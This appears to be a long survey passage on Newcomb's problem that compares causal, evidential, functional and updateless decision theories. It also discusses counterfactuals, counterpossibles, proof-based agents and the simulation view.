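Causalists usually adopt Lewis's account of what would have happened if you had acted differently. On that account, the past stays the same until shortly before the act, when a small breach of the laws, a "miracle", allows you to act differently. Suppose L is true and you are going to assert it. If you had denied it, the past would have been the same. But that past and L together guarantee that you assert L, so L would have been false and your denial correct. Now suppose L is true and you are going to deny it. By the same reasoning, L would have been false if you had asserted it. In general, whenever you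 would speak truly by asserting L, you would also speak truly by denying it. So under CDT, denying L is never the worse option, no matter how confident you are that L is true.

A causalist could adopt a different account, on which the laws would have been the same and the whole past slightly different if you had acted differently. CDT then gives the answers Ahmed wants in both of his cases. But Kment shows how to design a bet against this version too. It has the stakes in the table above, but the proposition is now that yesterday's actual state, together with whatever the laws are, guarantees that you keep your arm down. If the laws stay fixed when you suppose a different act, so does the truth of this proposition. CDT therefore recommends raising your arm again, and the causalist gets one of the bets wrong whichever account they adopt.

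### Elga's proof and Fusco's answer

In 2022 Adam Elga, describing himself as a causal decision theorist with a confession to make, turned the difficulty into a proof. Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, sets it out and then tries to answer it. D is a deterministic theory of the laws in which you are very confident. H is the proposition that the past was in one of the states that, according to D, lead to your raising your hand. You consider two decisions, with prizes k, m and t:

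| | Bet on the laws | Newcomb bet |
|---|---|---|
| **Raise your hand** | k if D is true | m if H is true |
| **Keep it down** | k if D is false | t for certain, plus m if H is true |

It seems obvious that you should raise your hand in the bet on the laws. The Newcomb bet has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the laws replacing the Predictor, m replacing the million, and t replacing the visible thousand. A two-boxer keeps her hand down to get t.

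Elga proved that no way of supposing an act, causal or evidential, supports both choices. Suppose a committed two-boxer gives D a probability of 0.9 on the supposition that she raises her hand. If D is true and her hand goes up, H must be true, so on that supposition H has a probability of at least 0.9. She would keep her hand down for any t, even a cent, so H must be at least as probable on the supposition that she keeps it down as on the supposition that she raises it. But if H is true and her hand stays down, D must be false. So on the supposition that her hand stays down, D is false with a probability of at least 0.9, and betting against D is at least as good as betting on it. The argument also works for numbers other than 0.9.

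Fusco replies that your credences can change when you learn what prizes are on offer. In her example, you live in Hoboken and can take a free bus to Secaucus. A predictor has left you $10 in Hoboken if she foresaw that you would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she foresaw that you would go. If you start out 75% confident that you will stay, staying is worth $7.50 and going is worth $3.75. Staying looks even better as you become more confident that you will stay. In a separate Newcomb problem, another predictor has put $20 in your bank account if she foresaw that you would stay, and you can collect $5 in Secaucus whatever she foresaw. Going is always $5 better, so you become sure that you will go. You start both problems with the same credences but have different ones by the time you act. Fusco argues that Elga's proof shows only that no single set of credences supports both of the choices he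 wants.

One could insist that you face both of Elga's bets at once, so that raising your hand or keeping it down settles both. Fusco answers that combining the prizes creates a different problem. Keeping your hand down no longer dominates unless t is larger than k, so a causalist can raise her hand when k is large enough and still consistently two-box.

But Fusco's main reply has a gap. Fusco grants that keeping your hand down is better in the Newcomb bet whatever your credences are. That includes the credences you would have after deciding to raise your hand in the bet on the laws. If those credences support raising it there, they support both choices at once, which Elga proved impossible. This problem is easy to miss in the New Jersey example because there is no such conflict there: your initial 75% already supports staying in one problem and going in the other. So a causalist needs more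 than shifting credences. She could hold the laws fixed in one bet and the past in the other, but she would need a reason for switching. Or she could allow herself to suppose impossible combinations, as in Daniel Nolan's 2017 account of counterfactuals. Kment notes that CDT with this account still recommends raising your arm in the bet on the past.

### When belief in determinism decides the rule

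Kment thinks that Ahmed's cases count against CDT and that some Newcomb cases count against EDT, and he offers a theory that combines the two. He first denies that what matters is whether your act would cause something good. Suppose the world will improve tomorrow if anyone presses a certain kind of button today. You have one, and so does Mary, who is certain to press hers this evening. If you press yours first, you will cause the improvement, but that gives you no reason to press it unless you care about who causes the improvement.

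His alternative is to hold fixed everything your decision doesn't affect, including the past and the laws, and to ask how each act would turn out given those facts. If determinism is true, the facts allow only one of your acts, and you don't know which. Kment therefore evaluates each act on the assumption that the facts allow it. Let w be your credence, on that assumption, that the facts also settle what you do. Then:

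Value of A = w × (EDT value of A if the facts settle your choice) + (1 − w) × (CDT value of A if they don't)

Suppose the Predictor is right 99% of the time and you think the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty. If you are certain that the past and the laws of nature settle your choice, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. If you are certain that they don't, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000.

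In practice, this theory comes close to plain one-boxing because the stakes are so unequal. Two-boxing is $1,000 better if the facts don't settle your choice, but $979,000 worse if they do. Suppose you are unsure whether they do, think you are equally likely to take one box or both, and trust the Predictor equally in either case. By Kment's formula, you should take one box if your credence that the facts settle your choice is above about 0.2%. Few people could honestly claim to be more than about 99.8% certain of indeterminism.

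Kment also considers the objection that his theory makes the values of acts jump. If you are certain that the past and the laws leave you a one-in-ten-thousand chance of acting otherwise, you should take both boxes. If you become certain that they leave no chance, the value of one-boxing rises from $500,000 to $990,000. He replies that the credences you should use also jump, because you assess each act on the assumption that the facts allow it. That is correct, but the jump in credences is the same jump one step earlier in the calculation, and the reply will reassure only those who already accept the assumption.

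### Foreknowledge and Price's account of causation

Price's argument for one-boxing uses chance instead of determinism. God offers you a free bet on a fair coin. A winning bet on heads pays $100, and a winning bet on tails pays $50. Satan, who can see the future, then tells you truthfully that when you bet, the coin lands tails about 99% of the time. You should bet on heads if you go by the coin's objective chances, but if you use Satan's information, heads is worth about $1 and tails about $49.50.

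Lewis held that your credence in an event should normally match what you take its chance to be, but he made an exception for news from the future. He said it would be an "obvious blunder" to keep your credence at one half if you knew how the tosses would mostly come out. Price finds this hard to reconcile with Lewis's CDT. In a version of the game where you may decline to bet, Satan tells you what happens *if* you bet. Because CDT uses unconditional credences, a causalist would apparently stay at 50% and bet on heads.

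But the causalist has an easy answer. The bet is free and she can be fairly sure that she will take it, so her unconditional credence in tails should reflect that. If she is more than about 34% confident that she will bet, her credence in tails is above two thirds, and CDT recommends tails.

She can't use this answer in Price's other version. There, the opaque box will hold $1,000,000 if a fair coin lands tails at midnight and nothing if it lands heads, and you can also take the visible $1,000. Satan tells you that in 99% of cases the coin lands tails for one-boxers and heads for two-boxers. Updating on what you expect to do still leaves two-boxing $1,000 ahead, as in the original problem. Price thinks you should take one box. He asks why, if it is a blunder to follow the chances when you have better evidence, it isn't also a blunder to follow causes. Lewis set such cases aside because he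 had no firm views about them, which Price regards as abandoning the debate.

To resolve the conflict, Price suggests understanding causal beliefs as a kind of expert advice about evidence. On this view, B depends causally on A if and only if an expert who was deciding whether to bring about A, and who cared about B, would treat A as making a difference to B's probability. If the choice is evidence about the box's contents from the chooser's own point of view, the contents depend causally on the choice in this sense, and CDT and EDT would both recommend taking one box. Price doesn't extend this to the smoking lesion, because he thinks a smoker's choice is not evidence to her that she has the lesion.

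Saying that your choice affects the box would mean only that it is evidence about the box from where you stand, not that you can change the past. Price doesn't insist on this new usage, and he recommends taking one box with or without it. If you keep the ordinary notion of cause, he argues, you should accept that CDT has exceptions, just as Lewis accepted exceptions to his rule about chance.

Two-boxers will say that relabeling the evidence as a cause gives them no new reason to act on it. Price anticipates this reply and asks why causation, as they understand it, should guide choice at all. He compares them to someone who thumps the table and insists on betting on heads because it offers an equal chance of a greater reward. The question is fair, but two-boxers can likewise ask why credences conditional on the act should guide choice. Everyone agrees that choices should reflect credences,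 but they disagree about whether to use these conditional ones, and Price's account of causation assumes that we should.

### Messages from the future

Nikk Effingham argued in 2020 that in time-travel cases even a causalist should choose as an evidentialist would. In one case, you have traveled back to an archaeological dig where you may keep whatever you find, and you badly want a certain statue. The next day's newspaper, which is probably accurate, reports that the person who found the statue has only one thumb. Everyone else at the dig seems to have two thumbs, and you have a pair of hedge clippers. Effingham thinks you should cut off a thumb, because he believes finding the statue depends causally on doing so.

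Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024), in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, reply that cutting off a thumb doesn't help you find anything. If the report is right, you must have one thumb to be the finder, but another one-thumbed person could still get there first. If you assume that everyone else keeps both thumbs, the report already implies that you will find the statue. You can then search with both thumbs and regret the accident in which you will apparently lose one. This seems right, and it shows that a causalist can accept news from the future without letting it determine her choice.

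In a 1982 letter, Lewis described a case of this kind, in which a knight can spend all his money on armor that would greatly improve his chances in a coming battle. A trustworthy source in the future tells him that he will survive, but not whether he bought the armor. Lewis wrote that he had no idea what the knight should do and saw "excellent reasons both ways". Effingham treats saving the money as the one-boxer's choice. Bourne and Caddick Bourne point out that it also resembles two-boxing, because if the knight survives either way, he is richer without the armor.

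Bourne and Caddick Bourne also defend the table-thumper. They argue that a causalist can consistently follow the chances in every foreknowledge case and accept that she may look ridiculous on the few occasions when she receives information from the future. Newcomb problems can't test decision theories, they say, because each side's choice is rational by its own standards and absurd by the other's. They are right that neither side can refute the other on its own terms, but consistency is a weak requirement, which even the bettor who risks a million dollars on indeterminism to gain one dollar meets. They allow that a sufficiently constrained case might leave no room for two-boxing. Ahmed's bet on the past comes close to such a case, since the causalist can defend raising her arm only by pointing to a loss that the past and the laws rule out.

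## The view that the prediction depends on the choice without being caused by it

Almost everyone discussed so far agrees that the contents of the opaque box don't depend on what you now choose. They disagree about whether your decision should still take into account the evidence your choice gives about the contents. A third group thinks the contents do depend on your choice. Like causalists, they think you should compare what would happen if you took one box with what would happen if you took both, and they agree that nothing you do now influences the past. But they hold that if you took both boxes, the Predictor would have foreseen it and the opaque box would be empty. It is hard to say what kind of dependence this is.

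### Had you chosen otherwise

Lewis argued that conditionals about what would have happened are vague, and that we make them precise differently in different contexts. Usually we keep the past as it was, and say that if you hadn't struck the match, it wouldn't have lit. But we sometimes reason backward, and say that if the match hadn't lit, you wouldn't have struck it. Philosophers call this backtracking. Lewis thought it was appropriate only in special contexts.

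Terence Horgan argued in 1981 that Newcomb's problem is one of these contexts. His later defense rests on act-independent knowledge, which *Against Newcomb* (2025) explains as knowledge that doesn't depend on any evidence about which act you will do. Before you have any idea what you will choose, you know that the forecast will very probably match your choice, but you have no such knowledge of whether the box is full. Horgan therefore held the match fixed and let the contents vary with the act. His argument gives a reason for using the table of right and wrong forecasts that Lewis excluded.

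Horgan tested the idea on a Predictor who is certain to be right, using the principle that you should choose the best outcome within your power. A one-boxer can argue that you lack the power to make the forecast wrong, so you can take one box and get $1,000,000 or take both and get $1,000, but you can't get $1,001,000 or nothing. A two-boxer can argue that you lack the power to change what is in the box, so dominance favors taking both. Both arguments use the same principle, and Horgan could not show that his own argument was the only rational one. He finally called the problem a "deep antinomy of practical reason", a conflict between principles that are each part of being rational.

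*Against Newcomb* objects that nobody can have the knowledge Horgan relies on. To know that your act will match the forecast, you would need to know both the act and the forecast, or know of some mechanism that links them. If the mechanism fixes your act regardless of your deliberation, you aren't making a decision. If your act depends on your deliberation, you can't be sure of the match until you have deliberated. But you can know that two copies of a novel end with the same word without having read either. Similarly, a Predictor might work out how your deliberation will go, and your act would still depend on that deliberation.

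Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that Gibbard and Harper's own formula can recommend one-boxing. Suppose the Predictor is right in the actual situation and in all those that could easily have arisen. Then in the nearest situation where you take one box, it has predicted this and the million is there, while in the nearest one where you take both, the box is empty. With the four payoffs valued at 0, 10, 100 and 101, one-boxing is worth 100 and two-boxing 10. To show that this needs no backward causation, Dorst considers the claim that, a year ago, he was one year away from going to the zoo. Whether that was true depends on whether he goes today, yet nobody would say that today's trip caused something last year.

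But the zoo fact is really a fact about today, whereas whether a box contains money is not. A causalist also won't grant that the Predictor is right in the nearest situation in which you choose otherwise. On Lewis's standard reading, that situation has the same past as the actual one, so the forecast is the same and the Predictor is wrong. Dorst replies that you couldn't be confident in the forecast while believing that the Predictor is often wrong in situations much like yours. But this confidence is about what people actually choose, and a causalist can have it without any view about what the Predictor would have done if those people had chosen differently.

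If determinism is true, the usual accounts of what would have happened have to suppose either a different past or different laws, as in Ahmed's bets. A forum post, *Why 1-boxing doesn't imply backwards causation*, argues for supposing a different past. It points out that we construct these alternative situations ourselves, and that one with a suitably altered past is at least consistent and still has causes running forward. Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, offers causalists an account on which neither the past nor the laws would have been different, so determinism alone doesn't force anyone to hold that the past would have been different.

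John Martin Fischer claimed that a two-boxer could accept the backtracking conditionals and still rely on dominance, though most people assume that accepting them commits you to one-boxing. Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, argued that Fischer's defense fails.

### A decision that comes before the forecast

Wolfgang Spohn reached one-boxing without any backtracking. He had been a convinced two-boxer since 1976 and had accepted the usual explanation that two-boxers end up poor because the Predictor rewards irrationality. By the time he wrote *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012), this explanation sounded self-pitying to him. He remained a causalist but changed the causal diagram of the problem.

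Your act and the forecast are strongly correlated and neither causes the other, so they should have a common cause. In Ellery Eells's diagram, this cause is an unknown factor that influences both the forecast and your decision, and your decision then causes your act. Once you know what you have decided, your act tells you nothing more about the factor, so you should take both boxes. Spohn proposes that the common cause is the decision itself. Deciding to take one box then causes the Predictor to fill it, in the ordinary sense of "cause", and later causes you to take it. A causalist should therefore decide to take one box.

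Spohn thought the point was clearer in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist will pay you $10,000 if, by midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow that would make you ill for a few hours. A scanner checks your intention, and you get the money whether or not you drink. If you think of yourself as deciding at noon, you know in advance that you will see no reason to drink, so you can't form the intention. Spohn said you should decide before midnight, and that really deciding includes refusing to reconsider. The decision then causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking, and it is a good decision because $10,000 is worth more to you than avoiding a few hours of sickness.

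Spohn's treatment of smoking shows how his view differs from EDT. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, he says you may as well smoke. But if the desire itself caused cancer, by some route other than smoking, you should avoid the desire, and so not smoke. For him, the evidence an act gives about an outcome matters to the choice only when the decision is the common cause of both.

But in Newcomb's problem you begin to deliberate only after the Predictor has finished. Spohn answers that you may already have been committed to one-boxing, and that deliberating only reveals this. The commitment might have gone unnoticed, just as you believed that there were no polar bears in Africa before anyone asked you. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account, and it does seem weak. Someone who is undecided in front of the boxes has no early decision to discover, and a decision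 she makes now comes too late to cause the forecast. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox* replies to Spohn by adding non-causal knowledge to the causal diagram, and also arrives at one-boxing. Other one-boxers had already gone further in this direction.

### The decision as the output of a function

*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) proposes treating a decision as the result of a computation that takes in your beliefs and preferences and produces an act. A Predictor who works out what you will do has to go through the same computation, or a good approximation of it. So the diagram of your situation should include the computation's output, with one arrow to your act and another to the forecast. You don't yet know the output, because you are still computing it. Under timeless decision theory, you should choose as though you were settling that output, and therefore both your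 act and the forecast.

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) developed this into a theory of the same name (FDT), which holds that a rational agent asks which output of her own decision function would have the best results wherever anyone computes that function. They call the relation between two systems that compute the same function subjunctive dependence. If one working calculator shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, you can be fairly sure that another on the far side of the world will too. Neither calculator affects the other, and they need not have a common history, since aliens could have discovered arithmetic for themselves and built the second one.

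The relation can be imperfect, because a cosmic ray might make one calculator give a wrong answer. It also includes ordinary causal dependence. A scribe who copies what the calculator shows would have written something else if the display had been different. But the relation excludes coincidence. If both calculators happen to be pink, the color of one doesn't depend on the color of the other.

To turn this into a formula, Yudkowsky and Soares borrow the "do" operator of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Applied to a causal graph, do(X = x) means setting X to x, ignoring whatever would normally have determined X, and recalculating only what lies downstream of it. Here are the two rules written in the same way as the earlier formulas:

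CDT value of A = Σ P(S | do(my act = A)) × U(A & S)

FDT value of A = Σ P(S | do(my decision function's output = A)) × U(A & S)

The two formulas differ only in what the agent supposes changed, but this makes a large difference to what changes with it:

| | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|
| **What leads to both the act and the forecast** | The agent's predisposition | The output of her decision function |
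| **What she supposes different** | Her act | The output |
| **What changes as a result** | Her act and her winnings | Her act, the forecast, the contents of the box and her winnings |
| **What stays the same** | The forecast and the contents of the box | Whatever doesn't depend on the output |

FDT's formula refers to itself, since the function it mentions is the one the agent is using to evaluate the formula. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as harmless, because she can have a variable that stands for the output without knowing its value. (FDT also treats observations differently from CDT, which matters when she can see into the box.)

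Suppose the Predictor is right 99% of the time. If the function's output is one-boxing, the agent takes one box and there is a 99% chance that it is full. If the output is two-boxing, she takes both and there is a 1% chance that the opaque one is full. The FDT values are:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So she takes one box, and she should be 99% confident that the million is there. She can't expect to gain by changing her mind and taking both, because that would mean her decision function had a different output. When she imagines a different output, she also imagines a different forecast and an opaque box that is probably empty. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, holding the forecast fixed while changing the choice is like imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still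 7336.

The same reasoning gives the man who met Death a stable answer. In their version Death is never wrong, survival is worth $1,000,000, and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000. An FDT agent expects to die in either city, so he stays in Damascus and saves the $1,000. A causalist who deliberates to equilibrium is 50.05% likely to stay and values each city at $499,500, although he knows he is going to die. Now someone offers him, for $1, a truly random coin that Death can't predict. If he tosses it to pick the city, he has a 50% chance of surviving. But under CDT this option is also worth $499,500 before the price of the coin, so he refuses to buy it. This result is damaging because the man himself would say that the coin raises his chance of survival from zero to one half. Ahmed had already raised a similar problem for CDT.

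### Predictors and lesions

EDT gives the same values for Newcomb's problem. The two theories differ when an act is a sign of something that doesn't depend on anyone's computation, as in the smoking lesion. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, 99% of people with the lesion get cancer, and 1% of people without it do. Smoking is worth $1,000 to you, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. If smoking is a sure sign of the lesion, EDT values refraining at $990,000 and smoking at $11,000, the same values it gives one-boxing and two-boxing.

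Under FDT, your credence that you have the lesion is the same whichever output you consider, because the lesion doesn't compute your decision. If this credence is p, refraining is worth $10,000p + $990,000(1 − p), and smoking is worth $1,000 more, so you should smoke. CDT gives the same answer for nearly the same reason.

In the full model, the lesion gives people a taste for smoking, and so changes the preferences that go into their decision functions. The agent has to choose without knowing which preferences she has, and smoking comes out ahead by only $1,000 × p. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that this is contrived. They add that if everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and there would be no correlation for an evidentialist to worry about. They recommend that philosophers abandon the case, which makes it a poor basis for preferring FDT to EDT.

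They offer a cleaner case, in which you can take either $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes people do the opposite of what they otherwise would, and they then need a $1,000 checkup. If you are almost certain that you will take the $1, then taking the $100 is a sign that a ray has hit you, so EDT recommends the $1. An FDT agent ignores the correlation and takes the $100. An evidentialist could ask why you would ever be so sure of taking the $1, but given that belief, EDT does seem to recommend the worse option.

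### Two offers to bind yourself

In 1969, Nozick challenged one-boxers to say how Newcomb's problem differs from cases like the smoking lesion, where almost everyone follows dominance. Yudkowsky's answer starts from what a causalist would want to do beforehand. His version of the lesion replaces smoking with chewing gum, because readers might find it hard to set aside the fact that smoking causes cancer. A gene makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and also inclines them to chew gum, which protects against abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die of an abscess. Among people without it, 8% of chewers and 11% of non-chewers do. Chewers die far more often overall because they are more likely to have the gene, but chewing lowers the risk whether or not someone has it.

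Suppose that before the Predictor examines a follower of CDT, someone offers to make it impossible for her to take both boxes. With a Predictor who is right 99% of the time, she expects $990,000 if she accepts and $11,000 if she refuses, because without the offer she will take both boxes and the Predictor will probably foresee it. She should therefore be willing to pay almost $979,000. But she wouldn't accept, even for free, an offer to make it impossible for her to chew gum or, in the other version, to smoke, because this would do nothing about the gene or the lesion. By CDT's own standards, then, Newcomb's Problem is different from the gum and smoking problems.

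This answers Nozick's challenge, but it doesn't show that you should take one box once the forecast has been made. The first offer is valuable because it comes before the examination and can still cause the Predictor to fill the box. A causalist would turn down the same offer after the examination, because it could only cost her $1,000. She can say that the two problems differ only before the examination. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Simon Burgess and James Joyce accept that a rational agent's advice to herself can change in this way. The offers support one-boxing in front of the boxes only if the forecast still depends on your decision function after the Predictor has finished.

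*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) describes what a CDT agent would do if it could rewrite its own decision procedure. It would one-box if the Predictor based the prediction on the rewritten agent. But it would still two-box if the Predictor had used an earlier version, because the rewriting couldn't have affected that prediction. An agent that took subjunctive dependence into account would treat the two cases alike.

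The contrast between predictors and lesions also limits FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares say the two differ because the Predictor builds an accurate model of the agent and reasons about her behavior, which a lesion doesn't do. But some predictors don't do this either. Pollock's Predictor consults a gene, and the one in Neal's town may rely on church membership and bowling scores. If their methods don't amount to computing your decision function, the forecast is related to your choice as a lesion is, and FDT apparently recommends taking both boxes. So an FDT agent has to know how the Predictor works as well as how often it is right. There may be no sharp line between the two kinds of predictor, since a detailed enough record of your traits begins to amount to a model of how you think.

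### What the conditionals mean

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a journal and later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. One objection is about language. Suppose the box in front of you is empty, the Predictor is sometimes wrong, and nothing you do can affect the box. Schwarz says that, in ordinary English, if you took only that box, you would get an empty box. He grants Horgan that a backtracking reading may become available when the Predictor is very reliable, but he thinks the ordinary reading is still available, and is much the more natural of the two when the Predictor is less reliable. *Two-boxing is irrational* is more sympathetic to backtracking, and doubts that English requires the ordinary reading for sentences such as "if I were to one-box, the predictor would have predicted that I would".

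Schwarz recommends that FDT's defenders stop making claims about what would happen if the agent did something, and say only that she ought to suppose that FDT has a certain output. They could easily accept this, since they already describe the situations an agent imagines as tools for choosing. But the theory would lose some of its appeal, because "What would happen if I took both boxes?" sounds like the right question for anyone making a decision. It is less obvious why an agent should care what would happen if a mathematical function had a different output.

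Schwarz also denies that causalists imagine anything like a broken calculator. When they consider what would happen if you took one box, they imagine that your decision function outputs one-boxing and that the forecast stays the same, which is possible if the Predictor can make mistakes. The calculator comparison therefore applies only to someone who holds the function's output fixed while changing the act, and Schwarz knows of no causalist who does so.

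### Supposing something impossible

A mathematical function could not have had different outputs. If FDT's output for Newcomb's problem is one-boxing, it could no more have been two-boxing than 6288 + 1048 could have been 3159. So an agent who wonders what would follow from the other output is supposing something impossible. Philosophers call conditionals with impossible antecedents counterpossibles. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is that there is no satisfactory account of them.

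Schwarz explains why the lack matters by considering how mathematicians refute a false supposition. To prove that there is no largest prime number, for example, they suppose that there is one and derive a contradiction. In such reasoning, anything that follows from the supposition counts as something that would be true, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT works this way, supposing that its output is two-boxing implies that the opaque box would be empty, but also that it would contain a million dollars.

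Schwarz also worries that FDT may involve incoherent probabilities. An agent who supposes that FDT has a different output presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, but basic arithmetic may imply that FDT does not have that output. She would then be certain of some statements and also of something they rule out, which the ordinary rules of probability don't allow. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a theorem of Joyce's, which derives expected utility from simpler conditions on preference, applies to FDT as well as to CDT, but Schwarz points out that the theorem assumes coherent probabilities.

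Another question is how much else the agent should change when she imagines FDT giving a different output. Suppose FDT outputs one act in Newcomb's problem and another in some unrelated problem. If imagining a different output in the first also changes the output in the second, FDT could recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different situation. Yudkowsky and Soares say that she should change all and only what subjunctively depends on the output she is considering, but they have no general method for finding out what that is.

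They reply that the difficulty is technical, not philosophical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unsettled conjecture were false, even though it may turn out to be necessarily true. They add that an FDT agent needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how this Predictor's forecast would change. The comparison with mathematicians is inadequate, because a mathematician is uncertain whether the conjecture is true, while an FDT agent may already have worked out what she will do. Soares and Fallenstein give a better example in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, using the question of whether P = NP, or roughly whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. We can say how internet encryption would fail if P were equal to NP, and this would still seem true after someone had proved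 that they are different. People can evidently tell better claims about impossible situations from worse ones, though nobody has a general rule for doing so.

Schwarz wonders why FDT needs an impossible supposition. The agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of person who takes both boxes in this problem, which is possible because such people exist. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar suggestion, that she imagine using a different decision function. They reply that the Predictor forecasts the output of her actual function, so she would also have to imagine everyone who predicts that function getting a different result, which brings back the original difficulty. Their reply seems too pessimistic for a Predictor who examined her, because if she had been a different kind of person, the Predictor would have seen that by ordinary causation. The impossible supposition seems necessary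 only for systems that never had contact with her, like the calculator on the other side of the universe.

### Which systems run the same algorithm?

FDT also assumes that there is a fact about whether two systems are computing the same function. The philosopher William MacAskill questioned this in a 2019 critique. He imagined a foreign calculator identical to ours except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If a minus sign means the same there as here, the foreign calculator computes the sum and then reverses its sign, which is a different algorithm. If the sign marks positive numbers there, the two calculators run the same algorithm and only the notation differs. Which description is right depends on how people use the calculators, not on anything inside them.

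This matters more for FDT than for its rivals, because what an FDT agent should do can depend on the answer. FDT needs more than a reliable correlation between the two outputs to distinguish the Predictor from the lesion, since evidentialists rely on correlation too. So it wouldn't be enough for a defender to reply that the exact description is unimportant as long as the outputs are correlated, as they are with the calculators, where anyone who knows the notation can read either one and work out what the other shows.

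Soares and Fallenstein ask how, in practice, an agent using their approach could recognize its own algorithm in another system if someone had written that algorithm in an unfamiliar programming language or deliberately obscured it.

### Two attempts at a definition

Soares and Fallenstein tried to define these suppositions precisely for updateless decision theory (UDT), a close relative of FDT in which the agent also considers different outputs of its own algorithm. They first used a graph like FDT's, with a node for each algorithm as well as for each physical event. The agent sets the node for its own algorithm to a possible output and follows the arrows to calculate the result.

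But someone has to draw the graph, and a full physical description of the world doesn't mark out which particles or transistors are carrying out which algorithm. Finding exact copies of the agent wouldn't be enough. Another system might do the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise, and the graph would have to show its behavior as depending partly on the agent's algorithm and partly on chance. Other systems might rely on a rough model of the agent, or behave similarly without referring to it at all. Nobody has a general rule for how changing the output of one algorithm should affect the others. FDT's formula takes the finished graph as given, so it doesn't solve this problem.

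Their second attempt uses proofs instead of a graph. It represents the world as a program, E, whose result is an outcome, and the agent as a program, A, whose result is an act. The agent then follows this procedure:

1. List the possible outcomes from best to worst.
2. Starting with the best outcome, go through the acts and look for a proof, in a standard system of arithmetic, that if A outputs this act, E yields this outcome.
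3. Do the first act for which there is such a proof. If there is none for any outcome, do the first act on the list.

With Newcomb's boxes and a Predictor who always computes A correctly, the best outcome on the list is $1,001,000. Neither act should provably lead to it, because one box is empty if the agent takes both, and one-boxing leaves the $1,000 behind. The next-best outcome is $1,000,000, and there is a proof that one-boxing leads to it, so the agent takes one box. Nobody has to find the copy of the agent inside the Predictor separately, because the proof already identifies it.

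The procedure isn't practical, because it requires knowing whether a proof exists anywhere in an infinite search. Soares and Fallenstein accept this, since they want a definition of the best choice, not a usable program. They are more troubled that the procedure can pick the wrong option. Suppose you use it to judge the options of a simple program that always outputs "Low". The possible outputs High, Medium and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1. You can prove in arithmetic that the program doesn't output Medium. In standard logic, a false statement implies everything, which was Schwarz's worry, so you can also prove that if the program outputs Medium, the outcome is worth 3. If the search reaches Medium before High, it will wrongly report that Medium is the best option.

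The procedure avoids this problem when an agent applies it to itself. Suppose arithmetic proved that the agent won't do a certain act. It would then also prove that the act leads to the best outcome on the list, and the search would succeed at the first outcome. If the agent then did that act, arithmetic would have proved something false. If it did another act that provably leads to the best outcome, it would get that outcome. So either the agent gets the best outcome on the list or no such misleading proof exists. In both cases, it gets the best outcome that it can prove an act would lead to. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen worked this out in 2014. The result is reassuring about the agent's own choices, but it doesn't explain what would have happened if the program that always outputs "Low" had done something else.

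An agent that relies on sound proofs can still do poorly. In a game devised by Vladimir Slepnev, a person and a proof-searching agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. The person knows that the agent can predict her perfectly, so she writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1. It gets less than she does because it is the better predictor, which let her count on it to give way.

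The procedure also needs a proof of exactly what each act leads to, so it doesn't work where chance plays a part, as with a Predictor who is right only 99% of the time. The obvious remedy, calculating expected utility given that A outputs a particular act, fails if the agent can prove that A won't output that act. The condition then has a probability of zero, and the usual formula for conditional probability is undefined. Soares and Fallenstein note that EDT has the same difficulty with acts that an agent is certain not to do. They were not sure that a satisfactory general method for reasoning about such suppositions exists.

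## The view that the chooser may be the predictor's simulation

The simulation view arrives at one-boxing without changing CDT's formula or relying on FDT's impossible suppositions. The Predictor may be so accurate because it simulates you. If so, then before it fills any box, a simulated person with your memories has the experience of standing in front of the boxes and trying to decide. That person's choice causes, in the ordinary sense, the Predictor to fill the opaque box or leave it empty, and you can't rule out that you are that person.

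### A chooser inside the forecast

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested that the chooser may be the predictor's simulation in his blog post *Dude, it’s like you read my mind* (2005). He imagines a chooser whose mind wanders from the boxes to a summer camp counselor who once lectured him about hidden candy bars. The chooser counts the letters in the camp's name, the counselor's name and "candy bar", gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. To foresee that choice, a predictor would have to foresee the memory and the counting. Aaronson calls predicting the choice "you-complete", meaning that anyone who could do it reliably could also predict everything else about you.

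Aaronson defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behavior. By this definition, a reliable Predictor contains a second copy of you. Pinching yourself won't tell you which copy you are, since the other one pinches itself as well. He concludes that you should take only the opaque box, and that you can do so without believing the future affects the past.

Neal reached a similar conclusion the next year, in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). That paper is about self-locating belief, which is belief about who or where you are in the world rather than what the world is like. Neal recommends reasoning from every detail of your memories, but not from information about your own place in the universe. A good simulation shares your memories, so you can't use them to tell whether you are the simulation.

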